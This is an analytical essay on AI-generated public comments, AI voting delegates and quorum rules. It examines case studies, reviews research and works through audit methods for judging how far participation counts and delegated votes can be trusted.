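Schmitz and colleagues found their 84 cases by searching 13 areas of government in 12 countries. With the help of a language model, they listed 2,288 services where AI might have caused a surge in demand. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made submissions easier, demand had changed in a way consistent with that, and an official or a reputable outside source had publicly linked the change to AI. A person checked every case. The 84 that passed came from 11 of the countries, and the requirement for a public statement ruled out the most candidates.

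Fewer than 4 percent of the candidates passed, but that isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. AI use may have gone unnoticed in some of the other services, and officials may have blamed AI for some surges that had other causes. A few of the surges began before the release of ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues argue that officials in so many places are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but officials read the same news, and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog. The researchers make no causal claim.

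The easily produced, polished text behind 87 percent of the cases doesn't always increase the number of submissions. In 34 of the 84 cases, submissions became longer or more complex but did not increase in number. In 8, only the number rose, and in 42, both changed. Most of the cases concern courts, benefits and other services, and only 27 percent involve channels such as consultations and information requests.

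### The South Coast air district

On 6 June 2025, the board that regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles voted 7 to 5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, according to South Coast AQMD's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*. The rules would have set rising targets for manufacturers' sales of zero-emission models and charged manufacturers for gas appliances sold beyond those targets. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments.

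Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", to run the email campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said in a sponsored interview in Campaigns & Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California Scored an Unexpected Victory*, that the company had contacted more than half a million people to get those messages. That is a response rate of about 4 percent, which a well-funded campaign could plausibly achieve without forging anything.

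There were probably fewer people than emails. Klink said in the interview that the district amended the rules halfway through, so he ran a second round, which produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total covers both rounds, the first produced about 5,000 emails and the second about 15,000, and anyone who wrote in both is counted twice.

Staff at the district became suspicious. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address, although a campaign platform may send emails this way with people's permission.

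The staff then contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had sent a comment or authorised someone else to send it. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their emails and three knew nothing about them. The agency said five replies were too few to draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

It was right to be cautious. Three out of five is 60 percent, but with so few replies the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 percent, and even that assumes the five were typical. Someone whose name was misused has more reason to answer than someone who clicked a button and forgot about it, but an invented person can't answer at all. Without any assumption about the 167 who didn't reply, the number of the 172 who would have denied knowing about their emails could be anywhere from 3 to 170. The three denials are good evidence that some emails went out without the named person's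 knowledge, but not that most did.

The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weaker. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, acknowledges that it isn't clear how the campaign used AI, although its headline calls the comments AI-generated. Takemura reports that Clevinger later denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district examined language patterns and metadata and didn't conclude that AI had generated the emails.

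It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the vote. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said CiviClick made "the ultimate difference". But Klink said this in an interview that promoted the company, and nobody knows how the board would have voted without the emails.

Board members had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the rules passed, and some members cited the threat before voting, according to LAist's *Southern California air quality regulators reject plan to phase out gas water heaters*. Klink said almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), a UCLA writer's critical account of the decision, quotes one member who wanted to leave the matter to the market. Another said some of his constituents were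 "ready to run him out of town". He may have meant the emails, but he could also have heard from constituents in person.

Two members changing sides would have reversed the vote, so a small influence could have mattered. An investigator could learn more by comparing what each member said about the rules before and after the emails arrived.

### Washington's tax sign-ins

In Washington State, people can sign in online for or against a bill before a committee hearing. In February 2026, the list for a House hearing on an income tax for high earners had about 130,000 entries, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. A year earlier, the record had been just over 45,000.

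Nearly 200 people told lawmakers about false entries. In *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, Wilson (2026) reports that the list included the names of dozens of leaders of three unions that supported the tax, and that a state senator's name appeared twice. Washington House Democrats (2026) announced that a first check had found potentially tens of thousands of instances of "fraudulent or duplicate data" and that the investigation was continuing.

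Fraudulent and duplicate entries are different problems. Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the tax, counted 22,251 duplicates for the House hearing. It conceded that some could be different people with a common name, but some names appeared 50 or even 100 times. People may also have signed in twice because they weren't sure the first attempt had worked. A search for duplicates also misses any forged entry that appears only once.

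Duplicates don't explain why the list was so one-sided. *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative*, a post on the personal blog Unmitigated Risk, analyses when people signed in. About 2,800 names against the tax appeared only overnight, as did 807 in favour. Without them, 90,408 names were against and 9,112 in favour, or about ten to one. Subtracting all 22,251 duplicates from the opponents as well still leaves them ahead by more than seven to one. About 90 percent of the opposing names would have to be false for the two sides to be equal.

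The timing of an entry is only a rough clue, because some people work at night and a forger can work during the day. It also reveals little about whether AI was used. Wilson's article describes the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system, while the Washington Senate Republican Caucus insists in *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* that the opposition was real and that the legislature's website has safeguards against bots. A simple script, or a patient person with a list of names, could have produced the same duplicates.

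Even without false names, the sign-ins on Washington's proposed millionaire's tax wouldn't have measured public opinion. Invest in Washington Now cites polls in which more than 60 percent supported the tax. Sign-ins are a better guide to how well interest groups can organise their members, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed millionaire's tax look unpopular*.

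The tax became law anyway. In July 2026, its opponents filed more than 500,000 signatures for a vote on repealing it, nearly twice as many as they needed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA income tax foes file signatures to get repeal measure on ballot* (2026). So the state had easily enough opponents to fill the sign-in list, though this doesn't show that they did.

### New Mexico's data centre comments

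The office of New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, reviewed all 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*). It could examine the internet addresses behind each comment as well as the names.

| Group of comments | Number | Where they came from |
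|---|---|---|
| One form letter supporting the project | 10,000 to 10,600 | About 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment |
| Mostly opposed to the permit | About 4,700 | 17 internet addresses |
| In the names of officials, local governments and organisations | 22 | One computer |

If the groups don't overlap, only about 2,100 to 2,700 comments fall outside them. Torrez concluded that a large part of the record did not come from "members of the public acting on their own".

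The number of addresses could overstate or understate how many people commented. Seventeen addresses sent an average of 276 comments each, which looks suspicious, but a campaign may have forwarded them for real people. Software can send messages through many addresses, so 9,000 separate addresses may not represent 9,000 people, and most of the comments from these addresses gave phone numbers from outside the state.

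The evidence of false attribution is strongest for the 22 comments from one computer, because several of the officials named said they hadn't written or authorised them. Residents had also reported finding their names on supportive comments after talking to the project's canvassers. All of this could be done without AI. Torrez wrote that the comments couldn't serve as a measure of public opinion until someone had verified them, but that his letter didn't establish who was responsible for any particular comment or what they intended.

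### An AI drafting tool on Change.org

Investigations like these start from a suspicious total, so they can't show what the total would have been without AI. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) had a comparison group. In 2023, the petition site Change.org introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before users in Australia.

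Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions and used a method called difference-in-differences:

*effect of the tool = change in the countries that had it − change in Australia*

Subtracting the Australian change removes anything that affected all four countries equally, such as people using ChatGPT on their own. The method assumes that the countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool, and the data from before its release support this.

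Access to the tool added about 55 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long. Petitions also used harder words and became more alike. But the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 7.7). The share that got a comment within 30 days also fell slightly, but that could be due to chance.

The number of people writing petitions stayed about the same. Having to write 110 words probably hadn't stopped most people from starting a petition, and the tool neither helped them find signatories nor signed petitions for anyone. The study is therefore evidence that making petitions easier to write doesn't always increase participation, but it doesn't show what would happen if agents signed petitions on people's behalf.

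The tool did make a petition's text less informative. Before its release, longer petitions with a more varied vocabulary were more likely to succeed, perhaps because their writers cared more or knew more about the issue. Length and vocabulary became poorer predictors of success once the tool could supply them.

### Letters and job applications

People who read comments may not notice that AI wrote some of them. *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023) describes an experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent American state legislators thousands of emails on policy issues in 2020, some written by people and others by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislative offices answered the AI-written emails only slightly less often than the human-written ones. An article in Governing, which appears to describe the same study, gives a total of 32,398 emails and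 reports that the offices couldn't tell which ones were fake. The study doesn't quite show that, because it measured replies, and an office may reply to an email it has doubts about. Current models write much better than GPT-3, so AI-written emails have probably become harder to recognize.

It is easier to estimate how much readers lose when text stops being informative in hiring, where employers choose between applicants partly by what they write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for freelance work. Employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job before language models arrived, but not afterwards.

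Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These figures assume a complete loss of information, so the effect in a real market may be smaller. They also can't be applied directly to public comments, because an employer picks one applicant, while an official has to consider everyone who writes.

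Cowgill and colleagues find in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2024) that AI can also make such signals more informative. This could happen, for example, if AI removes differences unrelated to ability. An employer may overlook a good engineer who writes poor English, and an official may overlook a resident whose account of a flooded cellar is hard to follow. The reader learns more if AI helps them explain what they know, but less if it helps people who know nothing sound just as convincing.

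### How to audit a count

Suppose a council receives 6,000 emails against a bypass and 1,000 in favour, and asks an auditor whether it can rely on those totals.

She should start by comparing them with past volumes. Controversial road schemes are a better baseline than the average agenda item, because a controversy can bring in thousands of letters without AI. A change to the website can also raise the count. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. An unusual total is a reason to look further, but it isn't enough to tell whether the cause was AI or an ordinary campaign with a large mailing list.

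Next, she should contact a random sample of the senders. If some emails arrived in distinct batches, as in New Mexico, she should sample each batch separately and weight each batch's results by its size. Where possible, she should find people's contact details independently, for example from the electoral roll, since whoever forged an email could also have supplied the address for replies. She should check the 1,000 supportive emails in the same way, because in both New Mexico and Washington there were odd patterns on both sides.

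Someone who approved a campaign's email may truthfully answer no to "Did you write this?" even if they agreed with every word. So the auditor should first ask whether the person knew about the email and agreed to have it sent, and only then ask who wrote it and how long it took.

| What the sender reports | Include in the verified total? | What the email reveals about effort |
|---|---|---|
| She wrote it herself | Yes | She spent some time on it |
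| AI drafted it and she approved the text | Yes | Little, unless she spent time on the facts |
| She approved a campaign's text | Yes | Very little |
| She gave an agent general permission and never saw the text | Report separately | Almost nothing |
| She knew nothing about it | No | Nothing |

AI-writing detectors are a poor substitute for these questions. Corpus and colleagues warn that the detectors may be biased, and even a perfect one would show only whether a person or an AI wrote the text. It would flag an honest email that a resident drafted with a chatbot and miss a forged one that a person typed.

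Then the auditor has to allow for people who don't reply. Without guessing what they would have said, she can calculate the two extremes:

*lowest share without consent = denials ÷ people contacted*

*highest share without consent = (denials + people who didn't reply) ÷ people contacted*

Suppose she contacts 400 of the 6,000 opponents and 240 reply, of whom 192 confirm their emails and 48 deny any knowledge of them. The share sent without consent is between 12 and 52 percent. Allowing for sampling error widens this to between about 9 and 57 percent, so roughly 2,600 to 5,500 of the emails had the sender's consent. If there are only 1,000 supportive emails, opponents outnumber supporters even at the low end of that range, and the auditor may not need a more precise answer.

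If she does, she should follow up with some of the people who didn't reply instead of writing to hundreds more. Suppose she picks 40 of the 160 at random, reaches them all by phone or in person, and finds that 20 knew nothing about their emails. That suggests about 80 of the 160 would deny sending theirs. Together with the first 48, they make up 32 percent of the sample, so her best estimate is that about 4,100 emails were genuine. If she had assumed that the people who didn't reply were like those who did, she would have estimated 4,800.

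A verified total still shows only how many people agreed to send an email. As the quarry example showed, an official can't use that total to work out how many people a project would harm unless she also knows how likely different groups are to write.

The council's report should therefore list the arguments separately from the totals and answer each one. In the South Coast case, some opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes, which deserved an answer however many of the emails were genuine. Others objected, incorrectly, that the rules would force people to give up gas appliances. If an argument depends on personal experience, such as a flooded cellar or a child with asthma, the council should check that the person exists and that the account is true before relying on it.

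## Deciding how far to trust votes cast by AI delegates

An auditor can show a resident an email sent in her name and ask whether she agreed to it. A vote cast by an AI delegate is harder to check. The delegate's owner agreed to let it vote, but she may have answered a few questions months ago and may not know that a vote is taking place. The auditor needs to find out whether she would have voted the same way, or voted at all.

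### Where votes are already automatic

Some automatic voting needs no AI. Token holders of Cardano, a blockchain, vote on its rules and spending, and can choose a preset option that abstains on everything. In 2025, ExxonMobil started a programme that lets small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street let investors in some of their funds choose a preset voting policy, such as one based on religious guidelines, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025). Only 2 percent of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot.

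AI delegates have mostly appeared in DAOs. DeGov, a voting platform, offers each DAO a single agent that votes for everyone who delegates to it. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes agents with declared biases, so that members can pick one they agree with. Event Horizon, a voting software company, gave each user a separate agent.

Public elections generally require voters to make their own choice. Britain and France let a voter appoint a proxy, but the proxy must be another registered voter, so software doesn't qualify. But a voter can still ask a chatbot how to vote and follow its advice.

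Event Horizon ran its trial in Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a network for cheaper blockchain transactions. In September 2024, the DAO's members lent the company's voting pool 7 million of the DAO's tokens for a year, to give small holders enough power to make voting worthwhile. A critic in *Event Horizon Updates*, a thread on the DAO's forum, recalled an estimate of more than 2,600 voters. For the first six months, the pool averaged 10 to 15 voters per proposal. The company then let users set up an AI agent by answering questions for less than two minutes, and two weeks later it had about 150 agents, according to Event Horizon's *The mission*.

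So the effort of voting had been keeping people away, even when they were offered voting power. But members had never approved a switch to AI, and the pool had also had trouble with fake accounts. L2BEAT, a research company that votes in the DAO, pointed out that the pool was the DAO's 19th biggest delegate. Members voted in 2025 to cut the loan to 100,000 tokens. In *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, several explained that they had wanted more people to vote and hadn't agreed to an AI experiment of that size. According to Shreves's *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, the loan expired around September 2025 and the DAO didn't renew it. The dispute was about permission and size, and it didn't settle whether the agents had voted as their owners would have.

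### What researchers have compared with real choices

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, compared AI votes with real ones. They gave language models the traits of real voters, such as age, education and political views, and had the models fill in each person's ballot. They created more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 elections. In US national elections with two options, the AI choices matched people's own 84.5 percent of the time. In Aarau, where 33 projects competed for the town's money, they matched 28 percent of the time for a hypothetical vote in a survey and about 6 percent for the real ballot.

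The models were older, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o Mini, and current models may do better. But a conventional prediction program with the same information did slightly better than the language models, so part of the problem was probably the limited information about each voter.

The winning projects chosen by AI and human votes matched much better than the ballots did, by an average of about 70 percent under two proportional counting methods. One of these methods, equal shares, divides the budget equally among the voters, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win no matter who votes. Majumdar and colleagues found that 84 percent of the winners stayed the same even when 80 percent of the voters dropped out. Equal shares may therefore be a good safeguard against inaccurate delegates, but this also makes a good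 match under it weak evidence that the delegates are accurate.

The study only simulated abstention. Everyone in it had voted, and the researchers removed the ballots of people whose survey answers suggested they might abstain because of low engagement, poor digital skills or distrust of institutions. They then replaced some of these ballots with AI ones. Adding 94 AI ballots for 126 voters with low engagement restored up to 50 percent more of what the result had lost than using AI to replace randomly chosen voters. That is encouraging, but people who vote despite low engagement may want different things from people who stay at home. Majumdar and colleagues also exclude people who abstain on purpose, and say AI representation might not be desirable for them.

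*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation that used no human data. Twenty voters made 50 decisions in a row. When a voter was absent, a delegate that had learned from her past choices voted for her. The researchers measured fairness over the whole series, for example by how long a voter went without a result she liked. Fairness held up reasonably well until voters missed more than half of the decisions.

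These delegates had an easy task. The simulated voters chose by weighing features of each option, such as cost, and the researchers designed the delegates to learn exactly that kind of weighting. Voters were also absent at random, so none stayed away because they knew too little.

In *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), a single AI voter considered 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, and its choices aligned strongly with the recorded votes. But it had access to data on how the voting was developing and how the token's price moved within three days of the vote, so it may have picked up hints of the result. Agreeing with the majority also isn't the same as representing a person, since a delegate that always sided with the majority would do well on this test but misrepresent everybody in the minority.

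The most realistic trial is Habermolt, a public website where an agent interviews its owner, keeps notes on her views and then joins discussions on a schedule, without asking her each time. The agents propose statements and rank them, and the site picks a winner. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports 140 discussions with 159 agents, and found that the site's method produced more representative statements than the nine others tested. But the judges were AI models working from the agents' own notes and opinions, so if an agent had misunderstood its owner, the judges would have relied on the same misunderstanding.

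Fulay and colleagues have no results yet, but they propose a check that most of this research lacks. Funds would predict how each investor would vote and compare the predictions with votes that investors cast themselves.

### When the delegate misreads its owner

Event Horizon asked the members of Arbitrum whether they would rather have 10 people voting by hand or 10,000 agents that match their owners' preferences 90 percent of the time. The answer depends on which way the agents' mistaken votes lean.

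Suppose 45 percent of the owners support a proposal and 55 percent oppose it. If the delegates misread one in ten people on each side, 46 percent of the votes are in favour and the proposal still fails. If they misread one in ten opponents but none of the supporters, 50.5 percent of the votes are in favour and the proposal wrongly passes, even though the delegates are now right 94.5 percent of the time instead of 90 percent.

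There are reasons to expect agents' mistakes to favour one side. Fulay and colleagues cite research in which language models predicted the opinions of majority groups better than those of minorities. The interview can also push everyone the same way. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent asked first about children's mental health will lean towards the ban, but the same parent will lean against it if first asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. If every agent opens with the same question, the errors won't cancel out.

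Giving an agent more general information about its owner may not help much. On Habermolt, agents with longer notes about their owners didn't write more distinctive opinions. Information about the issue itself does seem to matter. Accuracy fell most when Majumdar and colleagues left voters' attitudes to different kinds of project out of the instructions. A two-minute questionnaire on general values is therefore a weak basis for voting on a budget.

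### When the owner has no view

An owner who has never thought about a proposal has no opinion on it for her delegate to represent. The delegate can still cast a vote, but it will come from the model's defaults and whatever the delegate can loosely infer from her notes.

Rounding a predicted preference to a yes or no vote hides how uncertain the prediction was. Fulay and colleagues suggest that a fund could estimate the probability that each investor supports a proposal, then either round each probability to a yes or no or add the probabilities up. Suppose the model estimates that each of 1,000 investors with equal stakes is 60 percent likely to be in favour. Adding the probabilities gives 600 to 400, but rounding gives 1,000 to 0, which a reader would take for unanimous support.

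Fulay and colleagues also hope that a delegate could eventually vote as its owner would if she had time to study the question. That would be valuable, but it can't be confirmed from her actual votes, because she casts them without that study. A fund could test it by paying a random group of investors to study a proposal properly and comparing their votes with their delegates' predictions.

A delegate may not know what its owner wants, for example whether she would accept higher fees to fund a public project. Or it may know what she wants but not which option achieves it. Every member of a DAO wants secure software, but few can tell whether a particular upgrade is secure. Asking the owner resolves the first kind of doubt but often not the second. In the second case, the delegate has a reason to abstain even if the owner would have had a hunch, because an uninformed vote could swing the result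 against better-informed voters who want the same thing. This is known as the swing voter's curse.

A reasonable rule is that a delegate abstains unless

- its owner has stated a view on the issue, or on one close enough that tests show the view carries over, and
- where the question has a right answer, she has told it whose judgement to follow, or it has a record of being right often enough on similar questions.

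How often a delegate must be right to justify voting depends on the other voters. In McMurray's example with evenly spread expertise, people did best to abstain if they were less than 71 percent sure. The delegate's confidence must also be accurate, so that when it reports being 90 percent sure of its owner's view, she agrees about nine times in ten. This may be achievable, since Fulay and colleagues cite a study in which models that had seen a person's earlier votes on policy statements gave fairly reliable probabilities for their votes on new ones.

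Existing systems leave much of this to the agent. On Habermolt, the agent decides whether it knows enough to join a discussion, and Low and Duys conclude that agents need to get better at telling knowledge from guesswork. Event Horizon's pool recorded 317 votes for, 64 against and no abstentions on a plan to move some of Arbitrum's treasury, while 32 of its 384 votes on council pay were abstentions. These figures, from the voting app Goverland, include votes that people cast themselves as well as votes cast by agents. Still, it would be surprising if all 381 owners in the treasury vote had a view on where a DAO should keep its reserves.

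Event Horizon also proposed a different rule, under which the whole pool would abstain if a vote was close and the pool was likely to decide it. This would limit the damage from fake accounts and bad guesses, but the agents would vote only when they were unlikely to change the result. That suits a trial, but it would give small holders little influence.

### When delegates make the same mistake

Suppose three trustees of a village hall are choosing between two roofers by majority vote, and only one trustee knows which roofer is better. If the other two abstain, the group always chooses correctly. Now suppose those two vote through AI delegates that are each right 60 percent of the time. If the delegates guess independently, both are wrong 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the group is right 84 percent of the time. If both run on the same model and always make the same guess, they outvote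 the informed trustee whenever that guess is wrong, and the group is right only 60 percent of the time.

Independence matters even more in a large group. Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from 1785 that Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, uses as a starting point, holds that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, as long as each voter does a little better than a coin toss and they judge independently. Voters who rely on the same source can lose most of that benefit. A standard formula shows how much:

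*effective number of independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here n is the number of delegates and r is the correlation between their errors. r is 0 if one delegate's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes.

| Correlation between errors | 100 delegates count as | 10,000 delegates count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
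| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation r between delegates is 0.1, adding 9,900 delegates to the first 100 is worth less than one independent vote. No number of delegates can count as more than 1 ÷ r independent votes.

The formula describes how much chance affects the share of delegates that are right, but it doesn't give the exact odds that the majority is right, which depend on how the errors cluster. With 10,000 delegates that are each right 60 percent of the time and a correlation of 0.1, the majority will be right roughly three quarters of the time if the correlation arises because some questions are harder for the model than others. The correlation is the same if the delegates judge independently on nine questions out of ten and all copy a single guess on the tenth, but the majority will then be right about 96 percent of the time.

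An auditor can estimate the correlation from past questions where the right answer is known:

*r = (share of questions that two delegates both get wrong − e²) ÷ (e − e²)*

where e is the share that each gets wrong, averaged over many pairs of delegates. If each is wrong 20 percent of the time, two independent delegates will both be wrong on 4 percent of questions. If they are both wrong on 5.6 percent, the correlation is already 0.1. She needs results from a large number of questions to tell these apart, however many delegates there are.

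The same formulas apply when delegates predict what their owners want, with each owner's own choice as the right answer. The correlation that matters is between the delegates' errors, not their votes. If 90 percent of members really want lower fees, those members' delegates should vote alike.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for delegates in a live vote, but there are signs that it isn't close to zero. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion, with 1 meaning identical text. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their owners averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when agents first interviewed their owners on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without consultation began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive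 views. Agents can also word their opinions similarly but vote differently. But Event Horizon, in its *Agentic Governance Initiative*, also called the "lack of differentiation" between agents one of the greatest limitations of the approach.

Using several models may not solve the problem. Some Habermolt users ran agents outside the site, presumably on a wider range of models, and their opinions were just as similar, at 0.747. A single agent that votes for everyone, like DeGov's, has a correlation of 1 by design, though nobody will mistake its votes for many independent opinions.

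A mistake shared by many agents can do more damage when their pool votes as a block. Event Horizon wrote in 2025 that its pool gave all its tokens to whichever side won the internal vote. Under that rule, the vote on council pay, with 229 for and 123 against, would have put all the pool's tokens in favor. A shared mistake that changed a few dozen agents' votes could have switched them all to the other side.

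Strnad suggests discounting agents' votes according to how many agents share the same sources, though he calls a system of such agents an exercise in imagination for now. He also makes a case for partial abstention, where voters use only part of their voting power. Both could work in a DAO that wants the best answer to a technical question, because tokens are divisible. They are much harder to justify when members disagree about what they want. A member who uses a popular model is entitled to as much say as one who votes by hand, and the remedy in that case is to make sure her delegate has understood her.

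### What an auditor should require

**Accuracy on new issues.** Before relying on delegates, an organisation should ask a random sample of owners to vote on issues they haven't discussed with their agents. The owners should vote before they see the delegate's choice, since people tend to go along with a suggestion. If delegates match the votes of 84 percent of 300 sampled owners, the rate among all owners is probably between 80 and 88 percent.

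That figure means little without a comparison. Event Horizon's pool voted 199 to 20 for lowering Arbitrum's quorum. On a question like that, a delegate that always votes yes would match 91 percent of the votes without any information about its owner. The auditor should ask how often the delegate votes yes when its owner would vote no, and how often it does the reverse, with separate results for groups whose views may differ.

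A written rule should set out when the delegate abstains, and the system should record the reason each time. If delegates almost never abstain, the auditor should check what information about their owners they are basing their votes on.

Event Horizon's users could see how their agent was going to vote and overrule it. Habermolt's users could edit anything their agent wrote, and a weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to be wrong, yet only 8 of the 91 users with agents on the site ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked, so the organisation shouldn't treat silence as agreement. For important votes, such as a change to its constitution, it could count a delegate's vote only if the owner confirms it.

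**Separate reporting.** Suppose an association of 2,000 members votes on selling its clubhouse.

| Who cast the vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 180 | 240 | 20 |
| A delegate, and the member confirmed | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| A delegate, with no reply from the member | 520 | 310 | 240 |
| Total | 760 | 600 | 270 |

The sale passes by 160 votes, but it would have failed by 50 without the unconfirmed delegates. Correcting a yes vote cast for an owner who opposed the sale reduces the margin by two. So the result is wrong if more than 80 of the 520 unconfirmed yes votes, about 15 percent, were cast for opponents and no mistakes in the other direction offset them. Correcting a vote cast for an owner who would rather have abstained changes the margin by one.

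Past accuracy can't show whether that happened, because delegates that share a model may misjudge 5 percent of owners on most issues and 30 percent on this one. The auditor should contact a random 200 of the 520 owners, and a random 200 of the 310 on the other side, and ask how they would have voted on the clubhouse. If she can't reach enough of them, the association should hold the vote again before it sells.

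## Testing a threshold rule against automated participation

Suppose the association that voted on its clubhouse had a participation quorum of 40 percent. Only 560 of its 2,000 members, or 28 percent, voted or confirmed their delegate's vote. Counting the votes of delegates whose owners never replied, turnout was 82 percent. The association would have met the quorum only by including these unconfirmed votes.

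Other threshold rules fail in other ways, and some hold up fairly well. One way to test a rule is to keep everyone's opinion fixed, change only who uses agents and how, and see whether the result changes.

### One town, six patterns of voting

An imaginary town has 100,000 people eligible to vote. A proposed change has 30,000 supporters and 20,000 opponents, and the other 50,000 people have no view. The participation quorum is 40,000 votes, and the approval quorum is 25,000 yes votes. For the rejection quorum, assume the council has already made the change law, and the law stands unless the no votes are a majority and number at least 20,000. The results in the table are calculated from these numbers, not taken from a study.

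| Who votes | Yes | No | Participation quorum (40%) | Approval quorum (25%) | Rejection quorum (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people with a view, without agents | 18,000 | 12,000 | Fails | Fails | Law stands |
| Everyone with a view, through agents | 30,000 | 20,000 | Passes | Passes | Law stands |
| Supporters through agents, while opponents' agents all abstain | 30,000 | 0 | Fails | Passes | Law stands |
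| Everyone, with agents guessing yes for 55% of people with no view | 57,500 | 42,500 | Passes | Passes | Law stands |
| All supporters through agents, 60% of opponents without | 30,000 | 12,000 | Passes | Passes | Law stands |
| All opponents through agents, 60% of supporters without | 18,000 | 20,000 | Fails | Fails | Law falls |

No one's opinion differs between rows, but under the participation quorum the proposed change passes in three rows and fails in three. Without a quorum, it would pass in every row except the last.

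If everyone with a view has an agent, turnout is 50,000, so a boycott by 10,001 opponents, just over half of them, is enough to miss the quorum. They may not need to plan it, because agents built on the same model could each work out that abstaining serves their owners best. The supporters' best reply would be to find 10,000 more ballots of any kind, for example by signing up one in five of the people with no view. The result would then depend on which campaign was better at recruiting these people.

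When only supporters have agents, the change clears the participation quorum by 2,000 votes, but only because 12,000 opponents voted. If 2,001 of those opponents had stayed home, turnout would have fallen short of the quorum and the change would have failed.

Half of the votes in the fourth row are guesses. These include 27,500 yes votes, enough to meet the approval quorum even if no actual supporter voted. If the agents instead guessed yes for fewer than 40 percent of the people with no view, the change would lose under every rule.

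The rejection quorum does worst in the last row. Supporters of the law outnumber opponents by three to two, but the law falls because the opponents have agents and the supporters don't. The no votes exactly reach the quorum of 20,000, so the law would have survived if one agent had failed. When 60 percent of people with a view voted by hand, reaching that quorum would have taken about 33,300 opponents.

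None of the three quorums corrects an uneven spread of agents. In this town, opponents get more votes whenever supporters' turnout rate is less than two thirds of theirs. The change then fails, and a participation or approval quorum can't prevent this because it only adds a condition that the change has to meet.

### When everyone votes, the quorum does nothing

If all *N* eligible people vote yes or no, turnout is 100 percent, which meets any participation quorum. The winning side has more than *N* ÷ 2 votes, so a winning yes side always meets an approval quorum of *N* ÷ 2 or less, and a winning no side always meets a rejection quorum of that size. The quorum therefore never changes the result, which is decided by simple majority.

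Turnout doesn't have to reach 100 percent for this to happen. A majority is always more than half of the votes cast, so an approval or rejection quorum stops mattering once

*turnout ≥ 2 × quorum*

A participation quorum stops mattering once turnout reaches it. The town's approval quorum of 25 percent has no effect when turnout is 50 percent or more, as it will be once everyone with a view has an agent.

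An approval quorum can still block a change if enough ballots are blank. If 52,000 of the 100,000 ballots are blank, a change can win by 24,500 to 23,500 and still fall short of the required 25,000 approvals. So delegates that abstain when their owners have no view preserve some of the rule's effect. They don't preserve the effect of a participation quorum if blank ballots count as turnout.

The harsher rejection quorum that Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues tested is an exception, because it lets a large enough minority veto a change, and agents make that veto easier to use. With a 20 percent threshold, the town's 20,000 opponents could block the change if they all voted, no matter how many supporters turned out.

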